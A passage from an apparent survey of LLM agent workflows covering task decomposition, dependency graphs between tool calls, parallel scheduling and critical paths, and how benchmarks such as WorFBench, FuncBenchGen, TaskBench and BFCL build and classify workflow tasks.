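|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, no separate plan | 43.3 | 32 | 19 |
| Fixed plan, then execution | 43.3 | 17 | 27 |
| Reflexion, which retries the whole task with written feedback | 57.5 | 35 | 32 |
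| ADaPT | 71.6 | 44 | 52 |

The most informative comparison is with fixed plans, which Prasad and colleagues made more detailed than ADaPT's so that the executor could carry out each step without further division. These plans did worse than no plan in WebShop but helped in TextCraft, where recipes divide naturally into ingredients. ADaPT made about as many model calls as Reflexion, so extra computation does not explain its lead over that method.

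ReAct's 43.3% in ALFWorld is well below the 71% that Yao and colleagues reported with PaLM-540B. Prasad and colleagues used a different model and gave every type of task the same prompt, whereas the earlier prompts were specific to each type. They report that ADaPT also improved on executors with task-specific prompts.

ADaPT divided harder tasks more deeply. Its successful runs had an average maximum depth of 1.9 for TextCraft items with two levels of ingredients and 2.8 for items with three. Division also helped weak executors. When the ALFWorld prompt demonstrated only basic skills, ADaPT raised the success rate from 3.3% to 41.7%.

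The method depends on the executor recognising its own failures. The executor's reports closely matched the true outcomes in these environments, but Prasad and colleagues cite evidence that models assess their own work less reliably elsewhere. If the executor books a flight for the wrong day and reports success, the planner never steps in. Attempting a task before dividing it is also risky when actions are hard to undo. An executor told to arrange the whole Seoul trip might buy the flight and then fail to find a hotel. If the planner's new plan starts with "book a flight", the employee could end up with two tickets.

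### Adaptive and maximal division since 2025

*Runtime-Structured Task Decomposition for Agentic Coding Systems* (2026) replaces the executor's judgment with checks that a developer writes. The program validates intermediate results, for instance against a schema, and uses them to decide how to divide the task further. A schema, as in OpenAI's strict mode, checks only the form of a result. When a subtask fails, the system reruns only that subtask; with a fixed division, it would also rerun everything after it. *Select-Then-Decompose* (2025) adapts earlier, by having a model choose a division method for each task, weighing performance against cost.

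Unlike ADaPT, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) divides the task as finely as possible from the start. This requires more calls, and each one can fail. If each of *s* independent calls succeeds with probability *p*, all of them succeed with probability *p*ˢ. With a million calls and an average of one error per million, that probability is only about 37%. The paper's system, MAKER, therefore corrects errors at each subtask and discards outputs whose structure suggests a mistake.

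Small steps are easier to check, so they can be worthwhile even when an executor could manage larger ones. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) relies on this advantage, dividing work into units on which several agents can give comparable answers and take a majority vote. Voting would work better for adding up the cost of a trip than for choosing a hotel, where several answers may be equally good.

### The cool potato

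One WorFBench example shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model has divided a task badly or misunderstood it. In a simulated kitchen with 40 places and appliances, including a fridge, the agent has to "put a cool potato in garbagecan". One of its nine actions is "cool obj with recep" ("recep" means receptacle). The table compares the reference workflow with the answer from o1-preview, OpenAI's 2024 reasoning model.

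| Reference workflow | o1-preview |
|---|---|
| Go to where the potato is | Go to the fridge |
| Take the potato | Take the cool potato from the fridge |
| Go to the fridge | – |
| Cool the potato with the fridge | – |
| Go to the garbage can | Go to the garbage can |
| Put the potato in it | Put the potato in it |

Qiao and colleagues classify this as a granularity error, one of their four error types. They think o1-preview lacked the information that the fridge could be used for cooling, so it treated the potato as already inside.

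The label does not fit if granularity means the size of the steps, because each of o1-preview's four steps matches a single action on the list. "Go to the fridge" is finer than "go to where the potato is", which could mean visiting one cabinet after another. Splitting the steps further, for example by opening the fridge before taking the potato, would not add the missing cooling step. The label fits better under the volunteers' rule, because o1-preview's plan relied on a location that could not be inferred from the task or the action list. But that rule concerns unsupported information, so this is still a knowledge error.

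The model probably also knew that fridges cool food, since it went to the fridge to get a cool potato. More likely, it misread the request. In ordinary English, "a cool potato" is already cool, but in this task the agent has to cool it. The action "cool obj with recep" was a hint that o1-preview missed. A sentence explaining the convention would probably have helped more than an instruction to use smaller steps.

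ADaPT's method would fix only part of this mistake. After finding no potato in the fridge, the executor would report failure, and the planner could add a search. But if the search found the potato on a countertop, an executor that misread the task in the same way might throw it away without cooling it and report success.

### What coarse and fine steps cost

Combining several actions into one step can keep the agent or the user from making a decision between them. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a shop that could offer search, add-to-cart and checkout as separate functions or as a single purchase function. With the single function, an agent may be unable to compare products before buying. If "book a flight" is one step for a travel agent, the employee may not see which flight it chose until after the purchase. Ahn and colleagues therefore split a workflow wherever the user has to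 confirm something, such as a recommendation before a booking, even if one specialist could do both parts.

Dividing a task into very fine steps can obscure its purpose, so that an agent carries out a long series of clicks successfully but computes the wrong thing. Jiang and colleagues asked for hotels in Anchorage, ranked by their total distance to a set of museums. A browsing agent entered the museums as stops on a single route and used the length of that route instead of the sum of the separate distances. A short program got the correct totals by calling a directions function for each hotel and museum. This is only one case, and it was chosen by advocates of such functions.

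Fine-grained steps written in advance also commit the agent to details that it does not yet know. Prasad and colleagues warn that if a ten-step plan for the clean mug is written before anyone knows where the mug is, one wrong assumption can cause a series of errors. A workflow can avoid some of these guesses by specifying where a detail will come from instead of its value. For example, "Book the flight that the employee picks from the search results" does not name a flight, but it shows that the employee chooses one and that the booking has to wait for the search.

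## Dependencies between steps and what can run in parallel

A data dependency exists when one step's output is another step's input. In the Seoul trip, the flight booking waits for the flight search because it needs the flight ID. A state dependency exists when a step needs a condition that another step creates, such as a working phone connection. Two steps that need the same limited resource, such as a robot's only gripper or a single travel budget, cannot both use it at once.

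### Data, state and shared resources

Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling*, write a data dependency as

aⱼ = φⱼ(x, o₁, …, oₘ)

Here aⱼ stands for the arguments of call *j*, *x* is the user's request, and o₁ to oₘ are the outputs of the earlier calls that *j* depends on. For the flight booking, φ picks a flight ID from the search results and adds the passenger's name from the request.

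State dependencies don't fit this formula, because nothing passes from one call to the other. In *ToolSandbox* (2024), a benchmark whose tools read and change device settings, the tool for sending a message needs cellular service, which the agent cannot turn on in low battery mode. To share the Seoul itinerary, the agent may first have to switch off low battery mode and then turn on the service, although neither step supplies any part of the message. If it skips them, the message tool returns a connection error, from which the agent can discover the dependency. The power-flow solver that Badmus and Pandey describe reports success on an outdated network, so the agent gets no such warning.

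Badmus and Pandey find state dependencies by sorting tools into write tools, which change something that persists in the environment, and read tools, which only return information. They check each label by comparing the environment before and after a call. A read tool gives correct results only after the write tools that set up what it reads have run. In the Seoul trip, the two searches are reads, and both bookings and the message are writes.

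Researchers disagree about which of these dependencies a graph should show. *GAP* (2025), a method for planning with parallel tools, draws an arrow only where one subtask needs another's output, and takes a missing arrow to mean that two subtasks can run in parallel. Under this definition, an agent could send the message while it was still turning on the phone's connection. *StateForge* (2026), which generates training tasks for tool-using agents, also draws an arrow when one tool identifies the object that another acts on or establishes a condition that it needs. For instance, an agent may have to read an order's status to establish whether it can cancel the order. Two steps are independent only if no path joins them in either direction, so a missing arrow is not enough to show that they can run in parallel. No arrow joins the flight search (A) to the message (E), but E still has to wait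 for A because a path leads through the flight booking (B).

Shared resources are harder to show in a dependency graph. Suppose the employee has $1,500, the flight costs $900 and the hotel costs $800. Each booking fits the budget on its own, but if both calls check the balance at the same moment, both may go through, and the trip costs $1,700. Making the purchases one at a time would reveal the shortfall before the second. However, an arrow from the flight booking (B) to the hotel booking (D) would also rule out booking the hotel first, which works just as well. All six valid orders of the trip remain valid, since none of them runs two steps at once. The harness only needs to keep the purchases from overlapping, which it can do with a lock that allows one purchase at a time. The survey *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that parallel execution works best when dependencies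 are explicit and side effects are controlled.

### Where the arrows of the Seoul trip come from

To derive the arrows, one can go through the inputs of each step and ask who or what supplies them.

| Step | Supplied by the employee | Supplied by another step | Arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Search flights | origin, destination, date | – | – |
| B. Book flight | passenger | flight ID from A | A→B |
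| C. Search hotels | place, check-in, check-out | – | – |
| D. Book hotel | dates, guest | hotel ID from C | C→D |
| E. Share itinerary | recipients | booking details from B and D | B→E, D→E |

This procedure gives the four arrows of the original graph, all of them data dependencies. It works because the tools are few and their inputs have obvious sources. *ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attempted something similar for 50,011 tools. Three language models voted on whether each tool depends on another, and a fourth broke ties. Of the resulting graph's 147,503 arrows, only 43,087 are "hard", meaning that one tool strictly depends on the other. The remaining 71% are "soft" and apply only in some circumstances. Enforcing every soft arrow will often delay steps unnecessarily, but dropping them all will sometimes let a step start too early.

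### A dependency that the request never mentions

The table applies when the employee supplies the hotel dates. Suppose the employee asks only to "fly out on Monday evening and stay two nights". One flight lands late on Monday and another on Tuesday morning, so the check-in date depends on which flight the agent books, and the graph needs an arrow from B to C.

Neither the request nor the tool descriptions mention this dependency. The hotel search accepts any date, so an agent that runs both searches at once may fill in Monday. The call would match the schema, the hotel would confirm the booking, and the employee would pay for a hotel room on a night they spend on the plane. Other requests state the dependency. *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants a taxi an hour after a sightseeing tour ends. The agent can tell from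 this request that it has to choose the tour first.

Adding B→C turns the trip into a single chain, A→B→C→D→E, with one valid order and nothing to run in parallel. That may be stricter than necessary. The hotel search needs an arrival date, which is already in the flight search results, so the agent could pick a flight and then search for hotels while the flight booking goes through. But the chosen flight could sell out, and the agent might then book one that lands on another day. It would be safer to search for hotels early but book one only after the flight is confirmed, since a search for the wrong date wastes only a couple of seconds.

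### Scheduling and the critical path

Once the arrows are in place, scheduling is simple:

```
repeat until every step has finished:
    find the unfinished steps whose predecessors have all finished
    start all of them at the same time
    wait until they finish
```

This is the procedure from the first section for finding a valid order, except that it takes every available step at once instead of picking one. ParaAgent uses this version, a layered form of Kahn's algorithm, which was published in 1962. For the original Seoul graph, the layers are {A, C}, {B, D} and {E}.

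Suppose A takes 2 seconds, B 3, C 2, D 4 and E 1. In series, the trip takes 12 seconds. With enough executors to run everything that is ready, each step finishes at

finish(v) = duration(v) + the latest finish(u) among all arrows u→v

A step with no incoming arrows starts at zero.

| Step | Duration | Starts at | Finishes at |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Search flights | 2 s | 0 s | 2 s |
| C. Search hotels | 2 s | 0 s | 2 s |
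| B. Book flight | 3 s | 2 s | 5 s |
| D. Book hotel | 4 s | 2 s | 6 s |
| E. Share itinerary | 1 s | 6 s | 7 s |

The whole trip takes 7 seconds, the length of the path C, D, E. This is the critical path, the path through the graph with the longest total duration, and extra executors cannot shorten it. A faster flight booking wouldn't help either, because the path A, B, E takes only 6 seconds. Cutting the hotel booking from 4 seconds to 3 would save a second, but cutting it to 2 would save no more, because A, B, E would then be the longer path.

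The same calculation shows what the other dependencies cost:

| Dependencies | Total time |
|---|---|
| Original graph | 7 s |
| Original graph, but the two purchases cannot overlap | 10 s |
| Hotel search waits for the flight booking | 12 s |
| Hotel search waits for the flight search, hotel booking waits for the flight booking | 10 s |
| Hotel search waits for the flight search only | 9 s |

One missing arrow therefore makes the plan look 5 seconds faster than any safe version that waits until the flight is booked before searching for hotels. The compromise takes 3 seconds longer than the original graph. It adds 2 seconds by starting the hotel search after the flight search, and 1 second by waiting for a confirmed flight before booking the hotel.

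Running steps one layer at a time can also waste time. If the flight search took 5 seconds and the hotel search took 2, the hotel booking would still have to wait for the flight search. Booking the trip would take 10 seconds, compared with 9 for a scheduler that starts each step as soon as its own predecessors finish. An ordinary tool-calling loop behaves like the layered version, because the harness returns the results of all parallel calls together before the model chooses its next calls.

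These figures leave out the time the model spends writing its calls. An agent that makes one call at a time needs six model responses, five for the tools and one to finish. If it makes all the calls in a layer at once, it needs four. If each response takes 3 seconds, the totals rise to 30 seconds in series and 19 in parallel, and 6 of the 11 seconds saved come from using fewer model responses.

### How much time parallel calls save in practice

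LLMCompiler, a system from 2023, applies this kind of scheduling to language-model agents. A planner writes the calls and their dependencies, a second component dispatches each call once its inputs are ready, and an executor runs the calls in parallel. In its developers' tests, LLMCompiler ran up to 3.7 times as fast as ReAct, cut costs by a factor of up to 6.7 and improved accuracy by up to about 9%. These are the best results across several kinds of task, and a task gains little when each call depends on the one before it.

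In 2024, Qiao and colleagues estimated how much time workflows could save by running steps in parallel. They recorded how long ToolLlama, a model trained to use tools, took for each step when it worked through tasks one step at a time, then used those times to calculate the critical path through each workflow graph. The estimated average time was one-fifth to one-third shorter, depending on the test set. Because they calculated the parallel times from serial runs, the estimate assumes that the graphs are right and that simultaneous steps don't slow one another down.

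*W&D* (Lin, Liew and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 with web search and page-reading tools on 100 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online. Before every turn, the model received a message stating how many tool calls to make.

| | One call per turn | Three calls per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 66% | 68% |
| Average time per question | 1,522.6 s | 904.2 s |
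| Cost for 100 questions | $102.50 | $65.70 |

Three calls per turn cut the time by 40.6% and the cost by 35.9%. Accuracy differed by only two questions, too few to count as an improvement. More calls did not always help. With a limit of 100 turns, accuracy was 60% with five calls per turn and 63% with eight. With a limit of 10 turns, accuracy rose from 44% with one call per turn to 56% with eight, presumably because the agent was short of turns and could gather more in each.

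Parallel calls can also catch errors. In one case, the page-reading tool failed to open a document about university tuition and returned a made-up answer. An agent making one call at a time accepted it. The parallel agent had requested the information several times, noticed that the answers conflicted and searched again. This benefit doesn't depend on finding independent steps in a workflow. Web searches are also unusually easy to run in parallel, since they only read data and rarely interfere with each other.

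Tasks that require several different tools better test whether an agent respects dependencies. On ToolBench, a collection of 765 tasks, Yue, Wang and colleagues compared agents that call tools one at a time with agents that call them in parallel without working out which calls depend on others. Each agent had two attempts per task.

| Model | One call at a time | Parallel, no dependency plan |
|---|---|---|
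| Qwen3-4B | 30.9% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.0% | 31.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0% | 55.5% |

Parallel calling hurt Qwen3-32B badly and made little difference to the others. ParaAgent, a version of Qwen3-4B trained to write out a dependency graph before calling tools, solved 59.9%, but that comparison doesn't separate the effect of the graph from that of the extra training. In a narrower test, the researchers removed the part of the training reward that compares the agent's plan and calls with the dependency graph. Success on a single attempt fell from 49.7% to 44.6%, and the agent used slightly fewer turns. The researchers suggest that it had learned to save turns by sending dependent calls before their inputs were ready. A language model simulated the tools, so the experiment provides less evidence about the delays and side effects of real ones.

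### Writing a call before its input exists

A model that plans several dependent calls at once needs a way to refer to results that do not exist yet. Basu, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2024), in *NESTFUL*, give each call a label and let later calls use it. One task asks for the radius of a circle that covers half of a square poster with sides of 3.4 feet. The solution is a nested sequence of four calls:

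```
var_0 = square_area(3.4)
var_1 = divide(var_0, 2)
var_2 = divide(var_1, pi)
var_3 = sqrt(var_2)
```

The benchmark's JSON format is more verbose but works the same way. The harness replaces each label with the actual result and gets 1.3564 feet. The labels don't mark state dependencies, but they make data dependencies easy to extract, since any call that mentions var_0 needs an arrow from the call that produces it.

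NESTFUL contains more than 1,800 of these sequences, mostly for mathematical problems. GPT-4o, the best model Basu and colleagues tested, reproduced the whole reference sequence in 28% of tasks and reached the right answer in about 60%. The gap is partly due to tasks having more than one correct sequence, as when a model divides by pi before dividing by 2.

Those results are dated, but Popescu and colleagues ran the benchmark again in 2026 on small open models. Qwen3-8B chose the right functions almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.979, but got the whole sequence right in only 24.6% of tasks and the final answer in 34.5%. Its F1 score for arguments was lower, at 0.774, which suggests that connecting the calls was harder than choosing them. The same model scored about 90% on the parallel tasks of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used test, but Popescu and colleagues point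 out that those tasks contain no dependencies. The two benchmarks also differ in other ways, so the whole gap can't be attributed to dependencies. Still, a high score for parallel calling is not evidence that a model can handle nested calls.

### FuncBenchGen: finding a hidden graph

Maekawa and colleagues built FuncBenchGen to separate the effect of dependencies from everything else that makes a task hard. It generates artificial function-calling tasks, each with a hidden graph of functions. The model is given the function descriptions and a few known values, and must find a target variable's value by calling functions in a workable order.

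The program starts with a chain that has the desired dependency depth, the number of arrows on the longest path to the target. It then adds further required functions, called core functions, as predecessors of existing ones, without creating cycles or exceeding that depth. Lastly, it adds irrelevant functions, which are either connected, meaning they can take a core function's output as input but don't help find the target, or disconnected, meaning they share no compatible variables with the core functions.

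Each function gets a random name, such as func_yep, and its inputs and output get random types and subtypes. If one function's output has the same type and subtype as another's input, the second function can use that output. Maekawa and colleagues say that matching variable names would have made the tasks too easy. They compare subtypes to a function that accepts an employee but only makes sense for a manager. Similarly, the hotel search is described as taking a date, but the trip needs the date of arrival.

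Because the program generates every task during the test, a model cannot have seen the answers in training. A function called with a wrong value returns a random number instead of an error, so mistakes can pass unnoticed.

Maekawa and colleagues used 5, 10 or 20 core functions and added 0, 10, 20 or 40 irrelevant ones. The irrelevant functions were all connected, all disconnected or half of each. They also varied the depth and generated five graphs for each combination. Models could make at most twice the necessary number of calls. The table gives average success rates for the seven models.

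| Model | 5 core functions | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.5% | 38.2% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.5% | 14.4% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.5% | 13.8% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 7.6% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 8.2% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Maekawa and colleagues take the steep decline as a sign that the models can plan only so far ahead, but errors accumulating over more calls could explain much of it. If every required call had the same independent chance of being right, GPT-5's scores would correspond to about 94% accuracy per call with 5 functions and 91% with both 10 and 20.

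The number of calls cannot be the whole explanation, though, because depth mattered even when that number stayed the same. With 10 core functions, GPT-5 succeeded in nearly 90% of tasks at depth 1 but in fewer than 30% at depths between 4 and 8. At depth 1, nine functions feed directly into the target and can all run at once, while at depth 9 the functions form a single chain. The graphs with the most parallelism were therefore the easiest, probably because most of their functions need only values that the model has from the start. GPT-5 did slightly better on chains than on graphs of medium depth, which mix long paths with branches.

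Connected irrelevant functions lowered the performance of nearly all the models the most. Disconnected ones had mixed effects, and GPT-5 did better with them than with no irrelevant functions. GPT-5 also depended heavily on reasoning. With minimal reasoning and 5 core functions, it solved more than half of the tasks when there were no irrelevant functions, but fewer than 20% when there were any.

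The most common error was using a value that no earlier call had established, which means the model called a function before the functions it depended on had finished. This made up 67% to 81% of errors, depending on the model. Almost all the other errors gave a known variable the wrong value. Models seldom called functions that did not exist or gave the wrong number of arguments. In one run, GPT-5 skipped two required functions and twice called the target function with values from irrelevant functions.

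As a remedy, Maekawa and colleagues had every function also return a list of all the values found so far. The list adds no new information and includes values from mistaken calls. On tasks with 5 core functions and only connected irrelevant functions, it raised GPT-5's success rate from 62.5% to 81.3%. Most other models improved too, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 gained little or did slightly worse. GPT-5 had evidently failed many tasks because it lost track of values it had already found, not because it couldn't work out the dependencies.

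The scores are for 2025 models on tasks with meaningless names. In real work, a name such as bookFlight reveals much of the order of the steps. Real tasks can also be much longer, and the chains that *StateForge* generates for training average 69 calls.

A list of known values cannot reveal a missing state dependency, because the missing condition is not an input to any function. PowerDAG, the grid-analysis system described earlier, handles this case with a library of prerequisite rules, such as checking for voltage violations only after solving the power flow. Its developers extracted candidate rules from recurring patterns in expert workflows and had an expert verify them against the tools' documentation. In tests with ten models, the program that enforces these rules had to correct the agent at least once in 78.8% of runs. The program does not check tools that have no rule, so it can still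 miss a dependency that nobody has written down.

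## How workflow tasks are classified

Workflow tasks include booking a trip, analysing a power grid and cooling a potato. A model may handle one much better than another, so benchmark designers sort tasks into classes. Qiao and colleagues sort them by setting in WorFBench, while other benchmarks group them by the shape of the workflow or the pattern of tool calls.

### The four classes in WorFBench

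A function-calling task requires several calls to functions from a given list. In one example, someone researching basketball asks for Jayson Tatum's season statistics, the 20 players with the most assists in 2023, and the leading scorers of the 2011 playoffs. The workflow has three steps, and none depends on another's result.

Problem-solving tasks cover mathematics, common-sense questions and questions about pictures. They come from LUMOS, a framework and training collection that Yin, Brahman and colleagues (2023) presented in *Agent Lumos*. One of its questions about a picture is "The device in her hand is from which country?" The agent has to identify the device's brand and then work out which country the brand comes from.

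The embodied class includes the simulated kitchen task with the cool potato. It also includes online shopping, operating-system commands and database queries, which don't involve a body.

Open-grounded tasks are everyday procedures from WikiHow, a collection of how-to articles. Qiao and colleagues illustrate their method with a recipe of this kind, for grilled chicken wings:

```
1 mix brine → 2 brine wings → 3 rinse and dry ─┬→ 4 preheat grill ───────┬→ 7 cook → 8 serve

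└→ 5 toss in oil → 6 season ┘
```

The arrow from step 3 to step 4 looks unnecessary, since a cook could heat the grill while the wings are still in the brine. The recipe has three valid orders with the arrow and would have six without it. The sorting check misses this kind of mistake.

### Where the reference workflows came from

Qiao and colleagues took different starting material for each class of task from the source datasets. They kept two datasets out of training to test whether trained models could handle unfamiliar tasks.

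| Class | Datasets used in training and testing | Held-out dataset | Starting material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | ToolBench, ToolAlpaca | Seal-Tools | Correct function calls |
| Problem solving | LUMOS | – | Plans |
| Embodied | ALFWorld, WebShop, operating-system tasks | InterCodeSQL | Recorded successful runs |
| Open-grounded | WikiHow | – | Lists of steps |

For function calling, the researchers showed GPT-4 a correct call and had it write a thought that could have led to that call. They then ran the function to get an observation. From the thought, the call and the observation, GPT-4 wrote a short step in plain words, without naming the function. The thoughts are therefore plausible reconstructions rather than records of an agent solving the task.

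This method does not suit embodied tasks, where one step may cover many actions. But embodied tasks of the same kind have similar workflows. For instance, cooling a potato takes the same steps as cooling a tomato. So the researchers designed examples by hand for each kind of task, and GPT-4 followed them to condense each recorded run into a list of steps.

Problem-solving and open-grounded tasks already had plans, which only needed reformatting. But GPT-4 had also partly written the LUMOS plans. Yin and colleagues gave it solutions from existing benchmarks, such as worked answers to math problems, and had it rewrite them as subgoals. They preferred this to having it solve tasks from scratch, because GPT-4 got only about 20% of steps right on Mind2Web, a benchmark of web-browsing tasks.

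WikiHow had steps but no list of available actions, so Qiao and colleagues made a list for each task by mixing the correct actions with similar ones from a public library. They then used GPT-4 to add the arrows between steps for all four classes of task.

The researchers applied the automatic sorting check described earlier to all the graphs, but they applied the automatic retrieval check only to function calling, because the steps of embodied tasks varied little. They also dropped workflows with only one node or one edge. ToolBench needed extra filtering because GPT-3.5 had written its requests around functions that might have little to do with each other. For the test set, volunteers checked the size of the steps, the logic of the arrows and the quality of the task.

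The result was 18,679 training tasks, spread evenly over the four classes, and 2,146 test tasks, 723 of them from the held-out datasets. The average workflow has 4.17 steps. In the test set, 86% of workflows have at most five valid step orders, so the Seoul trip, with six, is more flexible than most.

### Classifying by shape

*TaskBench* (Shen, Song et al., 2023) classifies tasks by the shape of their graph. A "node" task uses a single tool, a "chain" uses tools one after another, and in a "DAG" a tool may depend on or feed several others. Single nodes and chains are technically DAGs too, so the third label means a DAG with branches. The basketball request fits none of the three categories well, because it needs three tools with no arrows between them.

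Shen and colleagues started with the graph and wrote the request afterwards, a method they call back-instruct. They built a large graph of tools and possible connections, and a program sampled pieces of it, each with a chosen shape and between one and ten tools. For each piece, GPT-4 wrote a user request that would need exactly those tools, and then filled in the arguments. The program sampled single nodes, chains and DAGs in a ratio of 3:7:8, and the finished benchmark has 17,331 tasks.

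This method gives control over the shape, but it may produce a request that nobody would make. Three experts rated 50 samples for naturalness on a scale from 1 to 5. Requests written from the full graph averaged 3.89, those written from the tools without their connections averaged 3.44, and those for which GPT-4 chose the tools itself averaged 2.18. Knowing the connections evidently helped GPT-4 write a sensible request.

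The benchmark covers three domains, and the meaning of an arrow depends on the domain. In the domains of Hugging Face AI models and multimedia tools, two tools are connected if one's output type matches the other's input type. The third domain has 40 everyday services, such as shopping and web search, with 1,560 connections (40 × 39), so any service can follow any other. An arrow between two services shows only the order in which the request uses them.

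This difference seems to matter more than shape. The table gives GPT-4's F1 scores from 2023, in percent, for predicting the arrows.

| Domain | Chains | DAGs |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face models | 55.73 | 56.39 |
| Multimedia tools | 69.29 | 71.64 |
| Everyday services | 83.47 | 42.01 |

DAG scores are lower than chain scores only for everyday services, which suggests that branching is not hard in itself. A likely reason for the gap is that the tools in that domain give no clue to the order of the steps, so the model has to infer it from the wording of the request. A branching order is more awkward to put into a sentence than a chain, which needs only "first" and "then". The scores are out of date, but they are still a reason not to treat a workflow's shape as a measure of its difficulty.

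### Classifying by the pattern of calls

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard began with categories for the calls in a single response:

| Category | Functions offered | Calls needed |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | One | One |
| Multiple | Several | One |
| Parallel | One | Several |
| Parallel multiple | Several | Several |

"Multiple" refers to the number of functions available, so a "multiple" task still has a one-step workflow. The basketball request would count as parallel multiple. The Seoul trip as a whole fits none of these categories, because they classify single responses and can't describe dependencies between them. Its two searches form a parallel multiple response, but the bookings have to wait for the results.

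Later versions added longer tasks. According to Gorilla, the Berkeley project behind the leaderboard, version 3 introduced multi-turn and multi-step calls in September 2024. Some multi-turn tasks start without a necessary function or piece of information. Version 4, announced in July 2025, added web search and memory.

EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, a guide to running the test, lists 22 sets of tasks in version 4 and gives the weights for the overall score. Web search and memory together count for 40%, and multi-turn tasks for 30%. The four categories in the table make up 20%, half of it from functions that users contributed. The last 10% tests whether a model refrains from calling a function when none is relevant. A model's overall scores from version 3 and version 4 therefore measure different things.

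The new weights reflect the models' results. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) report in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* that the best models did very well on single-turn calls, but that memory, dynamic decision-making and long-horizon reasoning were still open problems. The original categories had become too easy to separate the leading models.

### Is online shopping an embodied task?

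Other researchers classify web shopping, operating-system commands and SQL (the standard language for database queries) separately from household robots. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), the source of WorFBench's operating-system tasks, puts ALFWorld under games, WebShop under web tasks, and operating systems and databases under code. Yin and colleagues describe WebShop as a text game and InterCodeSQL as interactive code generation. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) also uses AgentBench but describes only the ALFWorld tasks as embodied.

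In all these tasks, the agent gets feedback from an environment that it can change or explore. A household agent opens a cabinet and learns what is inside. In one of Liu and colleagues' operating-system tasks, the agent has to make all the files in a directory read-only except its own, so it may need to list the files and their owners before deciding what to change. A shopping agent cannot compare products until its search returns some.

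Function calls return results too, so feedback doesn't set the class apart. Liu and colleagues model all eight of their environments as partially observable Markov decision processes. In such a process, the environment has a state that the agent can't fully see, each action may change that state, and the agent receives an observation. The Seoul trip and the kitchen fit this description equally well.

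An agent that works with web pages or databases also doesn't have the constraints of a body. A robot has to go to the fridge before it can open it, and it can't be at the fridge and the sink at the same time, so much of the potato workflow consists of getting to the right place. A shell command, by contrast, can read a file anywhere on the machine if it includes the full path, and several commands can run at once. In WebShop, the current page works a little like a location, since the agent has to reach a product's page before it can buy the product.

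The tasks also differ in length. Liu and colleagues estimate that a household task takes about 35 turns, an operating-system task 8, and a web-shopping or database task 5. An average score for the embodied class therefore combines very different kinds of work.

The difference between function calling and SQL is even smaller. Suppose the basketball statistics are in a database. WorFBench classifies finding the top scorers as an embodied task if the agent writes the SQL query itself, but as function calling if the agent calls a function, getTopScorers, in which a programmer has put the same query.

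The grouping makes more sense as a description of how the researchers built the benchmark. They had recordings of successful runs for ALFWorld, WebShop and the operating-system tasks, and GPT-4 could condense them all in the same way. Although this is a good reason to process the datasets together, it is a weak reason to expect the tasks to be similar for models.

### Four properties that explain more

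The workflow a task needs depends partly on whether the necessary information is available at the start, whether the agent can undo its actions, whether it is limited to a fixed set of actions, and whether the environment gives feedback. The table applies these four questions to WorFBench's classes, with the embodied class split up.

| Task | Information at the start | Undoing actions | Closed action list | Answer from the environment |
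|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | Mostly, except values that calls return | Lookups change nothing; bookings and messages may be final | Yes | Result or error |
| Problem solving | Mostly, though some facts need looking up | Nothing outside the model changes | Partly; some actions accept any question | From tools, but not from pure reasoning |
| Embodied: household | No, objects are hidden | Mostly | Yes, a few action types | Yes |
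| Embodied: web shopping | No, products appear after a search | Browsing yes, buying no | Mostly; the search text is free | New page |
| Embodied: operating system | Partly, files need inspecting | Depends on the command | No, any command | Output or error, sometimes nothing |
| Embodied: SQL | Partly, tables may need inspecting | Queries change nothing; updates may be final | No, any query | Rows or error |
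| Open-grounded | General method yes, local details no | Often not | In WorFBench yes, in life no | In WorFBench no, in life yes |

**Information.** Missing information matters most when it changes the structure of the workflow. In the Seoul trip, the steps and arrows are the same whichever flight ID the search returns. In another of Liu and colleagues' tasks, the agent must count the users whose home directory is outside the usual folder. It can plan to read the list of accounts, filter it and count what remains without knowing any user's name. But in the kitchen, the potato's location determines how many places the agent has to search. The reference workflow avoids this by putting the whole search into one coarse step, "go to where the potato is located".

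**Undoing actions.** When an action is hard to undo, the workflow may need extra steps. For example, making files read-only is reversible only if someone knows the previous permissions. A careful agent would save them first, which adds a step to the graph and an arrow from it to the permission change. For a database update, the agent can open a transaction and check the result before making it permanent. Liu and colleagues run their operating-system tasks safely in a Docker container, an isolated environment that they can discard after a mistake, but an agent that skips these precautions can still get full marks.

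**Closed action list.** If the list is closed, a program can compare each step with the available actions, as the retrieval check does. A short list can still be open. An agent whose only action is "run a shell command" can do almost anything on the machine, and LUMOS has an action that passes any question to a language model. For WikiHow tasks, Qiao and colleagues closed a list that is open in real life. They gave the model the correct actions mixed with some wrong ones, so it didn't have to think of brining the wings, as a cook would. Yet every model they tested scored lowest on this class, so a closed list doesn't make a task easy.

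**Feedback from the environment** lets the agent notice a mistake and change course. Some feedback carries little information. For example, a command that changes file permissions usually prints nothing when it succeeds, even if it changed the wrong files. In WorFBench, the model gets no feedback while planning, so this property affects only how a workflow might later run.

These properties can also describe individual steps, which helps with mixed tasks. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that WorFBench has no tasks that need both function calls and physical actions, such as looking up a recipe and then cooking it. A single label for the whole task would not show that a robot can repeat the lookup without consequence but can't undo the cooking.

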